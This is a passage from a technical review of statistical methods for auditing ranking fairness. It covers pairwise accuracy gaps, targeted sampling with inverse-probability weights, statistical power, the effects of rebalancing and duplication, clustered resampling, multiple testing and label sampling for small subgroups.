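If the hidden members resemble the labelled ones and are as common among clicked partners as among unclicked ones, the measured gap in percentage points is (1 − *h*) times the true gap. This is because a pair with a hidden member is really a same-group pair, and such pairs add the same accuracy to both sides of the comparison. For example, the invented accuracies that matched Google's published ratios were 64.0% when the user clicked the subgroup item and 86.8% when the user clicked the other, a true gap of 22.8 points. With *h* at 0.2%, the audit still measures 22.8 points, but with *h* at 29% it measures 16.2.

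So the shortcut normally hides part of a gap, but it can create one if the labelled members are unusual. For example, if mainly struggling video makers answer a survey about their identity, members of the same group who didn't answer will tend to outrank them, and the audit will count this as the rest outranking the subgroup.

Same-group accuracy for the rest is affected more because, when the subgroup makes up 30% of items, about half of the pairs that appear to contain two items from the rest include at least one hidden subgroup member.

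The shortcut does the most harm when the subgroup is large, which is also when an auditor needs it least. If the subgroup is 30% of items, the same ten million pairs and 5% coverage give about 10,500 mixed pairs with both labels known, so the auditor can ignore the unlabelled items. For a subgroup of 0.2%, the shortcut multiplies the data by 20 and barely changes the accuracies.

Beutel and colleagues at Google compare the subgroup with "the rest of the data", which they label "not subgroup". It is unclear whether this means every other item or only those they knew to be outside the subgroup. With a subgroup of 0.2%, the choice would hardly affect their accuracies, but it would greatly change how many pairs they had. A team applying the method to a larger group would have to choose between the two.

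### Choosing pairs on purpose

Almost all pairs from a uniform draw are unhelpful because they contain no labelled subgroup item. Suppose each query has 200 candidates. Only about 2% of queries then include a labelled subgroup item, and a random pair from one of those queries contains that item only 1% of the time. If the platform runs the experiment only on those queries and always includes a labelled subgroup item in the pair, every clicked pair is useful, and 2,000 clicked pairs provide as much information as ten million under the uniform design. The platform can also draw the other item from the roughly ten candidates per query that it knows to be outside the subgroup, so it doesn't have to guess which group unlabelled items belong to.

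*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from Google, seems to describe something similar. It defines pairwise accuracy on pairs that randomised experiments have "constrained to come from two different groups". A platform can meet this constraint by drawing pairs uniformly and discarding those from the same group, but it saves traffic only if it chooses cross-group pairs before showing them.

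Choosing pairs in advance changes which queries the data represent. Suppose a query has *a* labelled subgroup candidates and *b* labelled candidates from the rest, which makes *ab* possible mixed pairs. If the platform runs the experiment on a share *e* of such queries and draws one mixed pair from each, a particular pair has the inclusion probability

π = *e* / (*ab*).

In a uniform draw, all pairs from queries with 200 candidates are equally likely to be drawn, so a query with many subgroup candidates contributes more mixed pairs than a query with one. The targeted draw takes one pair from each query. The auditor corrects for this by weighting each pair by 1/π. The estimated accuracy is then the total weight of the correctly ordered pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs. For *A*(S > R), both totals include only pairs in which the user clicked the subgroup item.

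Suppose half of the clicked pairs come from general queries and half from specialist ones:

| | General query | Specialist query |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled subgroup candidates | 1 | 10 |
| Labelled candidates from the rest | 10 | 10 |
| Possible mixed pairs | 10 | 100 |
| Accuracy when the user clicked the subgroup item | 50% | 80% |
| Relative weight | 1 | 10 |

Without weights, the estimate is 65%. With them, it is (1 × 50% + 10 × 80%) / 11, or about 77%. A uniform draw would give the same result if users were equally likely to click in both kinds of query. If queries differ in their number of candidates, the auditor must also multiply each weight by the pair's probability under the uniform draw.

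The method works only if the platform records *a*, *b* and *e* when it draws the pair, because it may not be able to reconstruct the candidate set later. Weights also cannot recover pairs that had no chance of selection. A design that always includes a subgroup item gives no information about pairs in which both items come from outside the subgroup, so a platform that wants the same-group comparison should keep a small uniform experiment running alongside it. Very unequal weights make the estimate less precise.

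Targeting also requires the platform to look up group labels while it serves the experimental queries, and to put labelled subgroup items in second or third place more often than chance would. If YouTube did this with labels from its creator survey, even a few extra views would be hard to reconcile with its promise not to let the answers affect individual videos.

### Near ties in ordinary logs

Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, a team largely from Meta, propose a way to use ordinary logs after all. Their method looks for pairs of items from different groups to which the ranker gave almost the same score for the same query. If the ranker values both groups correctly, the two items should do equally well with users on average. For a subgroup S, the measure is

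MPC = average of [ outcome(*j*) − outcome(*k*) ], over pairs with *j* in S, *k* in R and 0 ≤ score(*k*) − score(*j*) ≤ ε,

where the outcome might be a click or a rating, and ε is the largest difference in score that still counts as a near tie. The subgroup item always has the same score as its partner or a slightly lower one. If it still does better with users, the ranker undervalues the subgroup.

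Using only near ties addresses a problem called inframarginality. Suppose, for example, that a bank lends to everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In one group, most of the approved borrowers have a 95% chance, and in the other most have 82%. The bank applied the same cut-off to both groups, but the first repays more often, which looks as if it was held to a stricter standard. Only borrowers close to the cut-off show whether the standards differ. A ranking has no fixed cut-off, so Korevaar and colleagues use near ties, where a small change in scores would reverse the order.

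If the measure is positive, adding a small bonus to the subgroup's scores would provably improve the ranking by the platform's own standard. The proof relies on two demanding assumptions: the measure is positive for every sufficiently small ε, and the expected difference in outcomes between two items depends only on the difference in their scores, not on the query or anything else. The method also assumes that a given difference in score means about the same in every query.

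The auditor has to choose ε. A small value keeps the comparison close to a true tie but leaves few pairs. The paper recommends sorting the pairs by their difference in score and using the smallest number that gives the test adequate power. One item can appear in several pairs, so an auditor who treats the pairs as independent will be overconfident.

Korevaar and colleagues tested the measure on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings from half a star to five stars, using genres in place of social groups. They trained a simple ranker on the earliest 80% of the ratings and tested it on the rest. Documentaries received ratings 0.278 stars higher on average than other films with equal or slightly higher scores, so the ranker undervalued them. The team then changed the scores to see whether the measure would respond:

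| Scores for documentaries | MPC, in stars |
|---|---|
| Lowered by a third of a standard deviation | 0.507 |
| Unchanged | 0.278 |
| Calibrated by genre | 0.066 |
| Raised by a third of a standard deviation | 0.006 |

The measure improved for every genre. The calibrated row is the most informative because a gap remained even though the team fitted the calibration to the test data itself, which is the best case for an item-by-item correction. For musicals and thrillers, calibration widened the gap. But the bonus for documentaries did not measurably improve the ranking as a whole, so the experiment gives little support for the practical benefit implied by the theorem.

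MovieLens is also an easy case because every film has a genre label and the test included only films that the user had rated. In a feed, users pay less attention to the lower item of a pair. The measure uses only pairs in which the subgroup's item is lower, so position bias would hide undervaluation. Korevaar and colleagues suggest using only adjacent pairs and including those in which the subgroup's item comes first, but the margins of error became much wider when they tried this.

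If a platform logs a billion queries that each show ten items, with the same *c* and *p* as before, about 450,000 pairs contain a labelled subgroup item and a labelled item from outside the subgroup. If 1% of these are near ties and the subgroup item is lower in half of those, about 2,200 pairs remain. This is far more than the 100 from the random experiment, but the logged pairs include only items that the ranker already placed high enough to be seen.

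The two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. The lazy model from the calibration example predicts 0.6 for every item in group A and 0.4 for every item in group B, so the gap between its mixed-pair accuracies is as large as possible. But for any ε below 0.2 it produces no near ties between the groups, so matched pair calibration has no pairs to compare and detects no problem. Korevaar and colleagues do not claim that their measure is better. They see the choice as part of an old dispute about classifiers, in which critics of calibration object that badly unfair decisions can satisfy it, and critics of equal error rates object that they can require deliberately worse decisions. There is good reason not to rely on near ties alone in an audit of under-ranking, because an item that the ranker has badly misjudged will rarely be in one.

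### Sampling more of one group

In *Fair Pairs*, Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024) tested whether including more subgroup items in the pairs makes the results fairer as well as more plentiful. They studied a related task, in which a computer builds a ranking entirely from pairwise judgements. They published a revised study, *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, in 2026.

One simulation has 400 people in two groups of equal size and skill, but the judges underrate one group. In each of 500 rounds, the computer selects 20% of the people, pairs them at random and simulates a judgement for each pair. It selects people at random, takes 75% of them from the underrated group, or favours those who have ranked high so far. Four methods then each turn the judgements into a ranking, which the researchers compare with people's true skill.

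Sampling more people from the underrated group barely changed the difference in accuracy between the groups. It moved the group up in the ranking with two of the methods, but for a bad reason. One of them, RankCentrality, had pushed members of the group towards both the top and the bottom of the list. The benefit faded as the number of judgements grew, and it required extreme sampling rates unless the groups were close in size. Ahnert and colleagues advise against relying on this kind of sampling.

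They also used real judgements, in which crowdworkers had picked the older person from pairs of photographs. The workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. In the 2024 study, which used the same two methods, drawing more pairs with women partly corrected this. But the women in that dataset were in fact younger on average. For the 2026 study, the researchers kept 2,403 men and 2,403 women, with equal numbers at each age. They report that the correction no longer worked, although a figure caption in the paper still describes an improvement.

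These studies build a ranking from judgements, whereas an audit like Google's uses clicks to test an existing ranking. The groups in the studies were also all far larger than 0.2%. But the reason for the failure applies to both tasks. If the judges are prejudiced, more judgements about a group repeat the prejudice, and in an audit the judges are the users who click. Extra subgroup pairs can therefore make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct prejudice in the clicks.

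How pairs are chosen can also do harm. When the computer favoured people who already ranked high in choosing pairs, it compared members of the underrated group less often and so ranked them less accurately than the other group. A platform that takes its pairs from ordinary logs selects items in much the same way.

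## How many pairs are needed, and what does rebalancing by group do to statistical power?

Adding subgroup pairs makes a measured gap more precise, but how much depends on how many pairs the audit already has on each side of the comparison. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is the usual measure of precision. It determines an audit's statistical power, the probability of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists.

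### From pairs to power

A ranker orders each pair either correctly or wrongly. If it orders a share *A* of them correctly, the variance of a single result is σ² = *A*(1 − *A*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *A* is one half. Averaging *n* independent pairs divides the variance by *n*, and for a difference between two independent averages the variances add. So for a gap between two accuracies,

standard error = √( σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂ ),

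where 1 stands for pairs in which the user clicked a subgroup item and 2 for pairs in which the user clicked an item from the rest.

An auditor usually declares a gap when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, half of all audits will miss it because their estimates fall below that threshold. To reach 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

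Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, turn this into a formula for the total number of observations:

*n* = 2.80² × ( σ₁²/*q* + σ₂²/(1 − *q*) ) / (*D* − *T*)².

Here *q* is the share of observations from group 1, *D* is the gap the auditor expects, and *T* is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, which may be zero. The tutorial covers classifiers, but the same formula applies here because accuracy over independent pairs is a proportion.

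For example, if accuracy is 0.50 for the subgroup and 0.68 for the rest, the ratio is 1.36, about the same as in Google's mixed pairs. With an even split, the formula gives 227 pairs with no tolerance, and about 434 if the auditor wants to show that the gap exceeds 5 percentage points. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs.

The required sample size depends on the accuracies themselves, not only on their ratio. The invented accuracies of 0.640 and 0.868 also match Google's ratio but require only about 104 pairs, because the gap is wider in percentage points and estimates of accuracies far from one half vary less. An auditor therefore needs a rough idea of the accuracies beforehand. Singh and colleagues suggest taking it from training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. If the pilot determines how the main study samples, they recommend pooling the estimates from both to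 avoid bias.

Their formula gives a slightly larger sample than they need. They test only whether the disadvantaged group does worse, so a threshold of 1.64 would be enough and would cut the required sample by about a fifth. They also point out that a company auditing itself may prefer to reverse the test, so that it has to produce evidence of fairness. In the usual version, a company can pass by collecting too little data.

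### The best split between groups

For a fixed total, the standard error is smallest when each group's share of the pairs is proportional to its standard deviation:

*q* = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂).

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Setting the derivative of the sample-size formula with respect to *q* to zero gives σ₁/*q* = σ₂/(1 − *q*). For accuracies of 0.50 and 0.68, the standard deviations are 0.500 and 0.466, so the best split is 52% to 48%, which saves less than one pair compared with an even split. Even for accuracies of 0.640 and 0.868, the best split is only 59% to 41%.

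Neyman allocation minimises the total number of pairs, which is the right goal only if all pairs cost the same. In an audit of a small subgroup, the platform usually has plenty of pairs in which the user clicked an item from outside the subgroup. With accuracies of 0.50 and 0.68, an even split needs about 114 subgroup-clicked pairs, but 61 are enough if pairs of the other kind are unlimited. When costs differ, the best ratio of *n*₁ to *n*₂ is σ₁/√*k*₁ to σ₂/√*k*₂, where *k* is the cost of one pair. If a subgroup-clicked pair costs a hundred times as much as the other kind, the auditor should collect roughly ten of the other kind for each one.

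### Three operations called rebalancing

Researchers use "rebalancing" to mean targeted data collection, discarding data from the larger group, or duplicating or reweighting data from the smaller one. All three can make a dataset look evenly split between the groups, but they have very different effects on statistical power.

The table starts with 200,000 independent clicked pairs. In 0.2% of them, the user clicked a subgroup item. The variance per pair is 0.24 on both sides, as it would be for an accuracy of 0.6.

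| Operation | Subgroup item clicked | Other item clicked | Smallest gap detectable at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 199,600 | 6.9 points |
| Discard most of the larger side | 400 | 4,000 | 7.2 points |
| Discard until the sides are equal | 400 | 400 | 9.7 points |
| Collect more subgroup-clicked pairs | 4,000 | 196,000 | 2.2 points |
| Collect equal numbers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.6 points |
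| Copy each subgroup-clicked pair 499 times | 199,600, of which 400 distinct | 199,600 | 6.9 points |

In the original data, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 subgroup-clicked pairs. The other 199,600 contribute about 0.2% of the variance. Discarding pairs from the larger side until the two sides are equal doubles the variance and reduces the power to detect a true gap of 5 points from 53% to 30%. A platform that needs to reduce computing time can instead keep ten pairs from the larger side for each pair from the smaller side, losing little power.

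Rebalancing adds information only when it is done by collecting data. With the same total of 200,000 pairs, a balanced collection can detect a gap one eleventh as large as an unbalanced one can. But that total leaves out the work of finding members of the subgroup. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking the reliability of released data, gives the example of a group that makes up 2% of records, where collecting 500 records from the group may mean screening about 25,000. The paper recommends fixing the group's sample size in advance, because a large random sample can still contain too few of its members to support conclusions about them.

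Duplication adds no information, but it can make an audit look much more precise than it is. If software treats the copies as new observations, it calculates a standard error of 0.16 points instead of 2.45, which makes the interval around the estimate about sixteen times too narrow. With a perfectly fair ranker, about 90% of such audits would report a statistically significant gap.

Giving each subgroup-clicked pair a weight of 499 has the same effect if the software treats the weights as counts. Weights that vary within a group also reduce precision somewhat. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If half of 1,000 pairs have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 10, as in the earlier example of general and specialist queries, they are about as informative as 600 equally weighted pairs. This loss may be worth accepting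 because the weights make the estimate represent the right mix of queries.

Beutel and colleagues rebalanced their training pairs so that each group supplied about half of the clicked items, but they do not say how.

### What rebalancing leaves unchanged

The accuracy within one kind of pair, such as *A*(S > R | *z*), does not depend on how many such pairs the dataset contains. Keeping a random tenth of them, or collecting ten times as many, changes only the precision of the estimate. The same is true of the other three group-dependent accuracies, and therefore of the same-group and mixed-pair gaps. But the pairs of each kind must be selected at random. If engineers collect extra subgroup pairs by looking for the ranker's mistakes, the measured accuracy will fall even though the ranker is the same.

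Overall accuracy does change, because it is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the mix of pairs. The next table uses the invented accuracies that match Google's three published gaps. Rebalancing raises the subgroup's share of unclicked items from 0.2% to 50%.

| | Original mix | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| *A*(S > S) | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| *A*(S > R) | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| *A*(R > S) | 86.8% | 86.8% |
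| *A*(R > R) | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Overall accuracy when the user clicked a subgroup item | 64.0% | 62.2% |
| Overall accuracy when the user clicked another item | 69.3% | 78.1% |
| Relative gap in overall accuracy | 8.3% | 25.6% |

The overall gap triples although the ranker has not changed. To get the overall figure from rebalanced data, an auditor has to restore the original weights.

The same problem affects a single accuracy figure computed over everyone. Kallus and Zhou show that the AUC of a whole population is a weighted sum of the AUCs within each group and the two xAUCs. Each weight is one group's share of the people with the positive outcome, multiplied by the same or the other group's share of the people with the negative outcome. Rebalancing by group can therefore change the AUC, even though the AUC does not depend on how common the positive outcome is. In their COMPAS example,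 where the positive outcome is not reoffending, the model's AUC would be 0.79 if 90% of the positives were white and 90% of the negatives were Black. With those shares reversed, it would be 0.63.

Rebalancing by group also changes click rates. Suppose users click the subgroup item in 30% of mixed pairs. With the accuracies in the table, the ranker places that item higher in about 28% of these pairs, so it appears to follow users' average preferences, as Google's ranker did. If an engineer rebalances the pairs so that users clicked each group's item half the time, the ranker places the subgroup item higher in about 39% of them. The two rates no longer match closely because the engineer changed the click rate.

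### Why mixed pairs are less lopsided

The split of 400 to 199,600 arises when an auditor compares all pairs, because few clicked items belong to a subgroup that makes up 0.2% of the collection. Every mixed pair contains one subgroup item, however rare the subgroup is, so the split among mixed pairs depends only on how often users prefer that item to the other.

If the subgroup's items are spread evenly and every item has a label, 200,000 clicked pairs include about 800 mixed ones. When users like both groups' items equally, they click the subgroup item in 400 of these pairs and the other item in 400, and the smallest detectable gap is 9.7 points with no pairs discarded. If users click the subgroup item only 30% of the time, the split is 240 to 560 and the smallest detectable gap rises to 10.6 points. Rebalancing mixed pairs would therefore add little power, and discarding any of them makes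 the estimate worse.

The smallest detectable gap is larger for mixed pairs (9.7 points) than for all pairs (6.9 points), but the actual gap can also be much larger in mixed pairs. With the invented accuracies, an audit would detect the overall gap of 5.3 points about 60% of the time and would almost never miss the mixed-pair gap of 22.8 points.

Beutel and colleagues give neither sample sizes nor intervals, so the precision of Google's own figures is unknown. The uncertainty could be considerable if label coverage was low. In the earlier example with 5% coverage, ten million clicked pairs left about 50 mixed pairs for evaluation. If those split evenly and showed the 35.6% gap, a 95% interval would run from about −3% to 89%. With 400 pairs on each side, it would run from about 25% to 47%. A large production system could have provided far more pairs than either example, which would make the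 35.6% figure reliable.

### Pairs that share an item

The calculations so far treat the pairs as independent, but when only a few subgroup items have labels, the same items appear in many pairs. If the ranker scores one popular video too low, it will misorder many of that video's pairs, so each further pair adds less information.

If each item appears in *m* pairs, and the results for pairs with the same item have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

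design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For 400 pairs from 20 items and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The pairs are worth 400 / 2.9, or about 138 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gap rises from 6.9 to 11.7 points. The table shows how the number of items affects the value of the data at the same correlation:

| Subgroup items | Pairs per item | Total pairs | Equivalent independent pairs |
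|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 138 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 199 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 364 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

Running the experiment a hundred times longer on the same 20 items adds only as much information as about 61 independent pairs. The total can never exceed the equivalent of 20 / 0.1 = 200 independent pairs, so an audit that reports only its number of pairs can look far stronger than it is.

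Repeated records also cause problems in other fields. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of how reproducible fairness audits are, compares error rates by race for a model that predicts hospital readmission among diabetes patients. Two of the groups exceeded the study's minimum of 30 readmissions, with 43 and 31, but those readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients.

Clustered resampling gives intervals that account for the same item appearing in several pairs. The auditor randomly draws, with replacement, as many subgroup items as the original data contains, including all of an item's pairs each time it is drawn. The auditor then recalculates the gap and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only 20 items, even this interval tends to be too narrow, because so few items may not reflect how much the subgroup varies.

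Resampling has to keep all of an item's pairs together, whether the user clicked that item or the other one. If the ranker overrates a subgroup video, it will rank that video above the other item both when the user clicked the video, which raises *A*(S > R), and when the user clicked the other item, which lowers *A*(R > S). The errors in the two accuracies therefore tend to have opposite signs, and the gap varies more than the simple formula predicts. Resampling the two sets of pairs separately would miss this extra variation.

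Users can also repeat across pairs. To account for repeated items and users, an auditor can add the variance from resampling items to the variance from resampling users, then subtract the variance from resampling individual pairs.

The xAUC needs a different variance calculation because it compares every positive case from one group with every negative case from the other. A hundred of each make 10,000 pairs but only 200 people, so the pairs are not independent. An average over all such combinations is a generalised U-statistic, and its variance is the sum of two parts. For the first, the auditor calculates the share of negative cases that each positive case outscores, then divides the variance of these shares by the number of positive cases. The second is the same calculation for the negative cases. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.28 on both sides, the standard error is about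 4 points, whereas treating the 10,000 pairs as independent would give about half a point. Kallus and Zhou use the two-part variance for their intervals, following earlier work by DeLong and colleagues.

An auditor who takes many pairs from each logged query should resample whole queries. This is unnecessary in the Google experiment because each query produces only one pair.

### Testing several levels or groups at once

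With four levels of engagement and three criteria, an auditor who follows the Google definitions has twelve gaps to test. If there are no real gaps and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With four engagement levels, each test uses 1.25% and needs about 42% more pairs to reach 80% power. Splitting the data reduces power even more. If the 400 subgroup-clicked pairs and the 199,600 others divide evenly between the engagement levels, the smallest detectable gap at each level is 16.4 points, compared with 6.9 for a single test on all the data.

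The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share of the flagged results below a chosen level, such as 5%. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if no gap exists. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/*m*, the second with twice that, and so on. The procedure flags every result up to the last one within its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so it flags the first three, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

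*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) combines this procedure with p-values from resampling. It proves that the control works in large samples if the groups do not overlap or the outcome is binary. Whether the ranker ordered a pair correctly is a binary outcome, so this result suits pairwise audits. However, the paper's method resamples single observations, and a pairwise audit would have to resample whole items. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same procedure but calculates p-values differently.

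Testing only an average across the levels avoids the problem of many tests. The Google team's simple average gives each level the same weight, so it also remains valid after rebalancing between levels. However, the rarest level can contribute most of the uncertainty. If 400 subgroup-clicked pairs fall into levels of 250, 100, 40 and 10, their simple average is only as precise as 115 pairs would be without the split. The ten pairs in the smallest level account for nearly three quarters of the variance.

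### Why small samples exaggerate absolute gaps

Many audits report only the absolute size of a gap. In small samples this overstates unfairness, because random errors in either direction count as a gap. When there is no true gap, the average absolute gap is about 0.8 standard errors, which is 11 points for a fair ranker with an accuracy of 0.6 and 25 pairs on each side.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common summaries of the gaps between many groups have this upward bias. They also simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. All six summaries they tested, including the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, overstated the true differences, and by more as the groups got smaller. A platform could therefore conclude that its system is less fair by language than by age just because there are more languages than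 age bands.

The variance between groups is easier to correct. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the groups' average squared standard error, so an auditor can subtract an estimate of that error. For example, if 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, the uncorrected standard deviation between groups would be about 5.7 points, although the true one is zero.

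Resampling does not fix the bias. In the simulations with equal accuracy, none of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, for either the uncorrected or the corrected variance, because resampling adds a second round of random error to data that already contain some. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each resampled estimate, and the resulting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations. In a real dataset on incomes, the usual intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age in how often a model recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

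With two groups, the easiest solution is to keep the sign of the gap, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out on average. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a signed measure but then takes the largest gap over all pairs of groups. Picking the largest of several noisy estimates again tends to overstate the true gap.

### Groups too small to test

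Some groups are so small that no result could count as a statistically significant gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "no-power" zone. In the paper's analysis, an auditor can conclude that a group of ten is at a disadvantage only if at least six members receive a negative decision when 30% of the whole population does, eight when 40% does, and nine when 50% does. When 90% does, even a group whose members all receive negative decisions must have at least 35 members to support that conclusion.

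The same reasoning applies to pairs if a misordered pair counts as the negative result. If the ranker misorders 30% of pairs overall, an auditor with ten subgroup-clicked pairs would need to find at least six misordered. An audit with about six pairs per cell, as in the earlier example with 5% coverage, could detect only extreme failures.

The usual way of calculating intervals also fails for very small samples. If the ranker orders all six pairs in a cell correctly, the estimated accuracy is 1, the estimated variance is 1 × 0 = 0, and the interval has no width. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use the standard method, a Wald test, only when each group has at least 30 positive and 30 negative results. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, updates this with the observed counts, and simulates many plausible values of the gap. If the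 middle 95% of those values exclude zero, they report a gap.

They compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 points on two public datasets, using 20 random splits of each. For one small group, the threshold flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while the test's result was the same every time. For one large group, the threshold missed a smaller gap that the test detected. In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" of fairness for the smallest gap an auditor can detect in a group of a given size.

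Recent simulations show how quickly power improves with group size. For *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers created groups for which a model correctly recognised 70% of positive cases, compared with 85% in a large reference group. The table compares how often their test detected this gap of 15 points with what the standard-error formula predicts:

| Positive cases in the group | Detected in the simulation | Predicted by the formula |
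|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 11% |
| 30 | 52% | 43% |
| 120 | 95% | 95% |

The formula is thus a reasonable guide for planning, even for fairly small groups, but the Wald method is less reliable as a test on small groups. On a real dataset in the same paper, it flagged 41 to 57 of about 1,500 gaps that a more stable test did not, and it missed none that the other test flagged. For the most extreme groups with fewer than ten positive cases, the Wald statistic was about forty times too large. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical models, also found that Wald intervals contained the true value less often than they should in very small groups.

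In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) simulated datasets of 500 cases and varied the size of the smaller group. The groups' average errors differed by 0.25, half the standard deviation of the individual errors. The better of his two tests detected this difference in 31.5% of simulations when the smaller group had 50 members, 90.8% when it had 100, and 99.9% when it had 250. His method searches for groups with unusual errors. Directly comparing two groups chosen in advance would have more than 80% power even with 50 members in the smaller group, so it is the better choice for an auditor who already knows which subgroup to study.

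A pass or fail verdict can be fragile when the interval is wide. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models with different numerical settings and checked whether the gaps stayed within 5 points. Changing the settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point limit and none of the other 43.

When an auditor cannot confirm a gap in a small group, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling the result "unresolved" and reporting the measured gap, its interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or merge the group with similar ones, although merging can hide a problem that affects only one of them. If the auditor has reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the group's trait could influence them.

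## Which items should be labelled when labels are costly?

When an audit is too small to settle whether a gap exists, the auditor may be able to buy more labels, though rarely enough for every item. Suppose people can check the group membership of 5,000 items out of a million. If the auditor picks them at random, most of the money goes on items that barely affect the result, because few users see them or they lie outside the subgroup. The auditor can give more useful items a higher chance of selection, provided the later calculation accounts for the unequal chances.

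### Correcting for unequal chances

The auditor can weight each labelled item by 1/π, the inverse of its inclusion probability, just as in the targeted draw of pairs. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated total = Σ *y* / π, over the labelled items,

where *y* is whatever the auditor is adding up. To count subgroup members, *y* is 1 for a member and 0 for any other item. An item with a one in four chance of a label counts as four items, because on average the sampling passes over three like it.

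Take five videos, of which B and E belong to the subgroup. The auditor decides separately for each video whether to label it.

| Video | In the subgroup? | Chance of a label | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 100% | 1 |
| B | Yes | 50% | 2 |
| C | No | 50% | 2 |
| D | No | 25% | 4 |
| E | Yes | 25% | 4 |

The estimated number of members is 0 if neither B nor E gets a label (a 37.5% chance), 2 if only B does (37.5%), 4 if only E does (12.5%) and 6 if both do (12.5%). The average estimate is 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 2 + 0.125 × 4 + 0.125 × 6 = 2, the true number, so the estimator is unbiased. A single sample can still give an estimate far from 2, such as 0 or 6. The estimator is unbiased for any set of labelling probabilities, as long as the auditor knows them and none is zero.

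Analysing only the labelled items as if they were the whole collection can misstate the subgroup's share. In a large collection with the same mix as these five videos, 30% of the labelled items would belong to the subgroup, although the true share is 40%. Collecting more labels under the same design would not remove the error.

Dropping items from a ranking also moves up the items below them. Suppose an item's exposure, meaning the attention it gets from its place in the ranking, is 0.5 in first place and halves with each place below. An item in fifth place has an exposure of about 0.03. If the four items above it have no labels and the auditor drops them, it appears to be in first place, with an exposure of 0.5.

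### Sampling more from the top of the ranking

Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, applied the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to fairness in rankings. They did not study pairwise accuracy. They measured each group's share of the top 30 places, and its exposure, for which they used

exposure = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(*i* − 1), over the places *i* in the top 30 that the group holds,

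where γ is a number below 1 that sets how fast attention falls. To estimate either quantity from a sample, they divide each labelled item's contribution by its inclusion probability.

The design favours items near the top because the top places matter most for exposure. In a list of *R* items, the item in place *r* gets a weight proportional to 1 + 1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/*R*. With 100 items, first place gets about six times the weight of last place. When several ranking systems are audited, the design averages each item's weights across all of them, so that one set of labels can be used for every system.

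They then sort the items by weight into buckets of *m* items, where *m* is the number of items they can label. They draw a bucket *m* times, with heavier buckets more likely to be drawn. If they draw a bucket *k* times, they label *k* random items from it. An item's inclusion probability is therefore the probability of drawing its bucket in a single draw.

Kırnap and colleagues used three datasets:

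| Dataset | Rankings | Items | Group studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 800 simulated systems, 50 queries, 100 results per query | 1,000 documents | Half of the documents |
| TREC Fair Ranking, from a shared research task | 10 systems, 635 queries, about 7 documents per query | 2,671 documents | About 4 documents per query |
| Book recommendations | 100 books for each of 5,000 users | About 500,000 books | Women authors, about 24 books per user |

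Every item in these datasets had a group label, so the researchers could hide 90% of the labels and compare each estimate with the true value. These are the typical errors on the synthetic data, averaged over ten samples. The differences measure how far a group's share of the top 30 is from a target of one half.

| Quantity estimated | Weighted sampling | Uniform sampling | Unlabelled items dropped |
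|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| Absolute difference | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.136 |
| Squared difference | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.110 |

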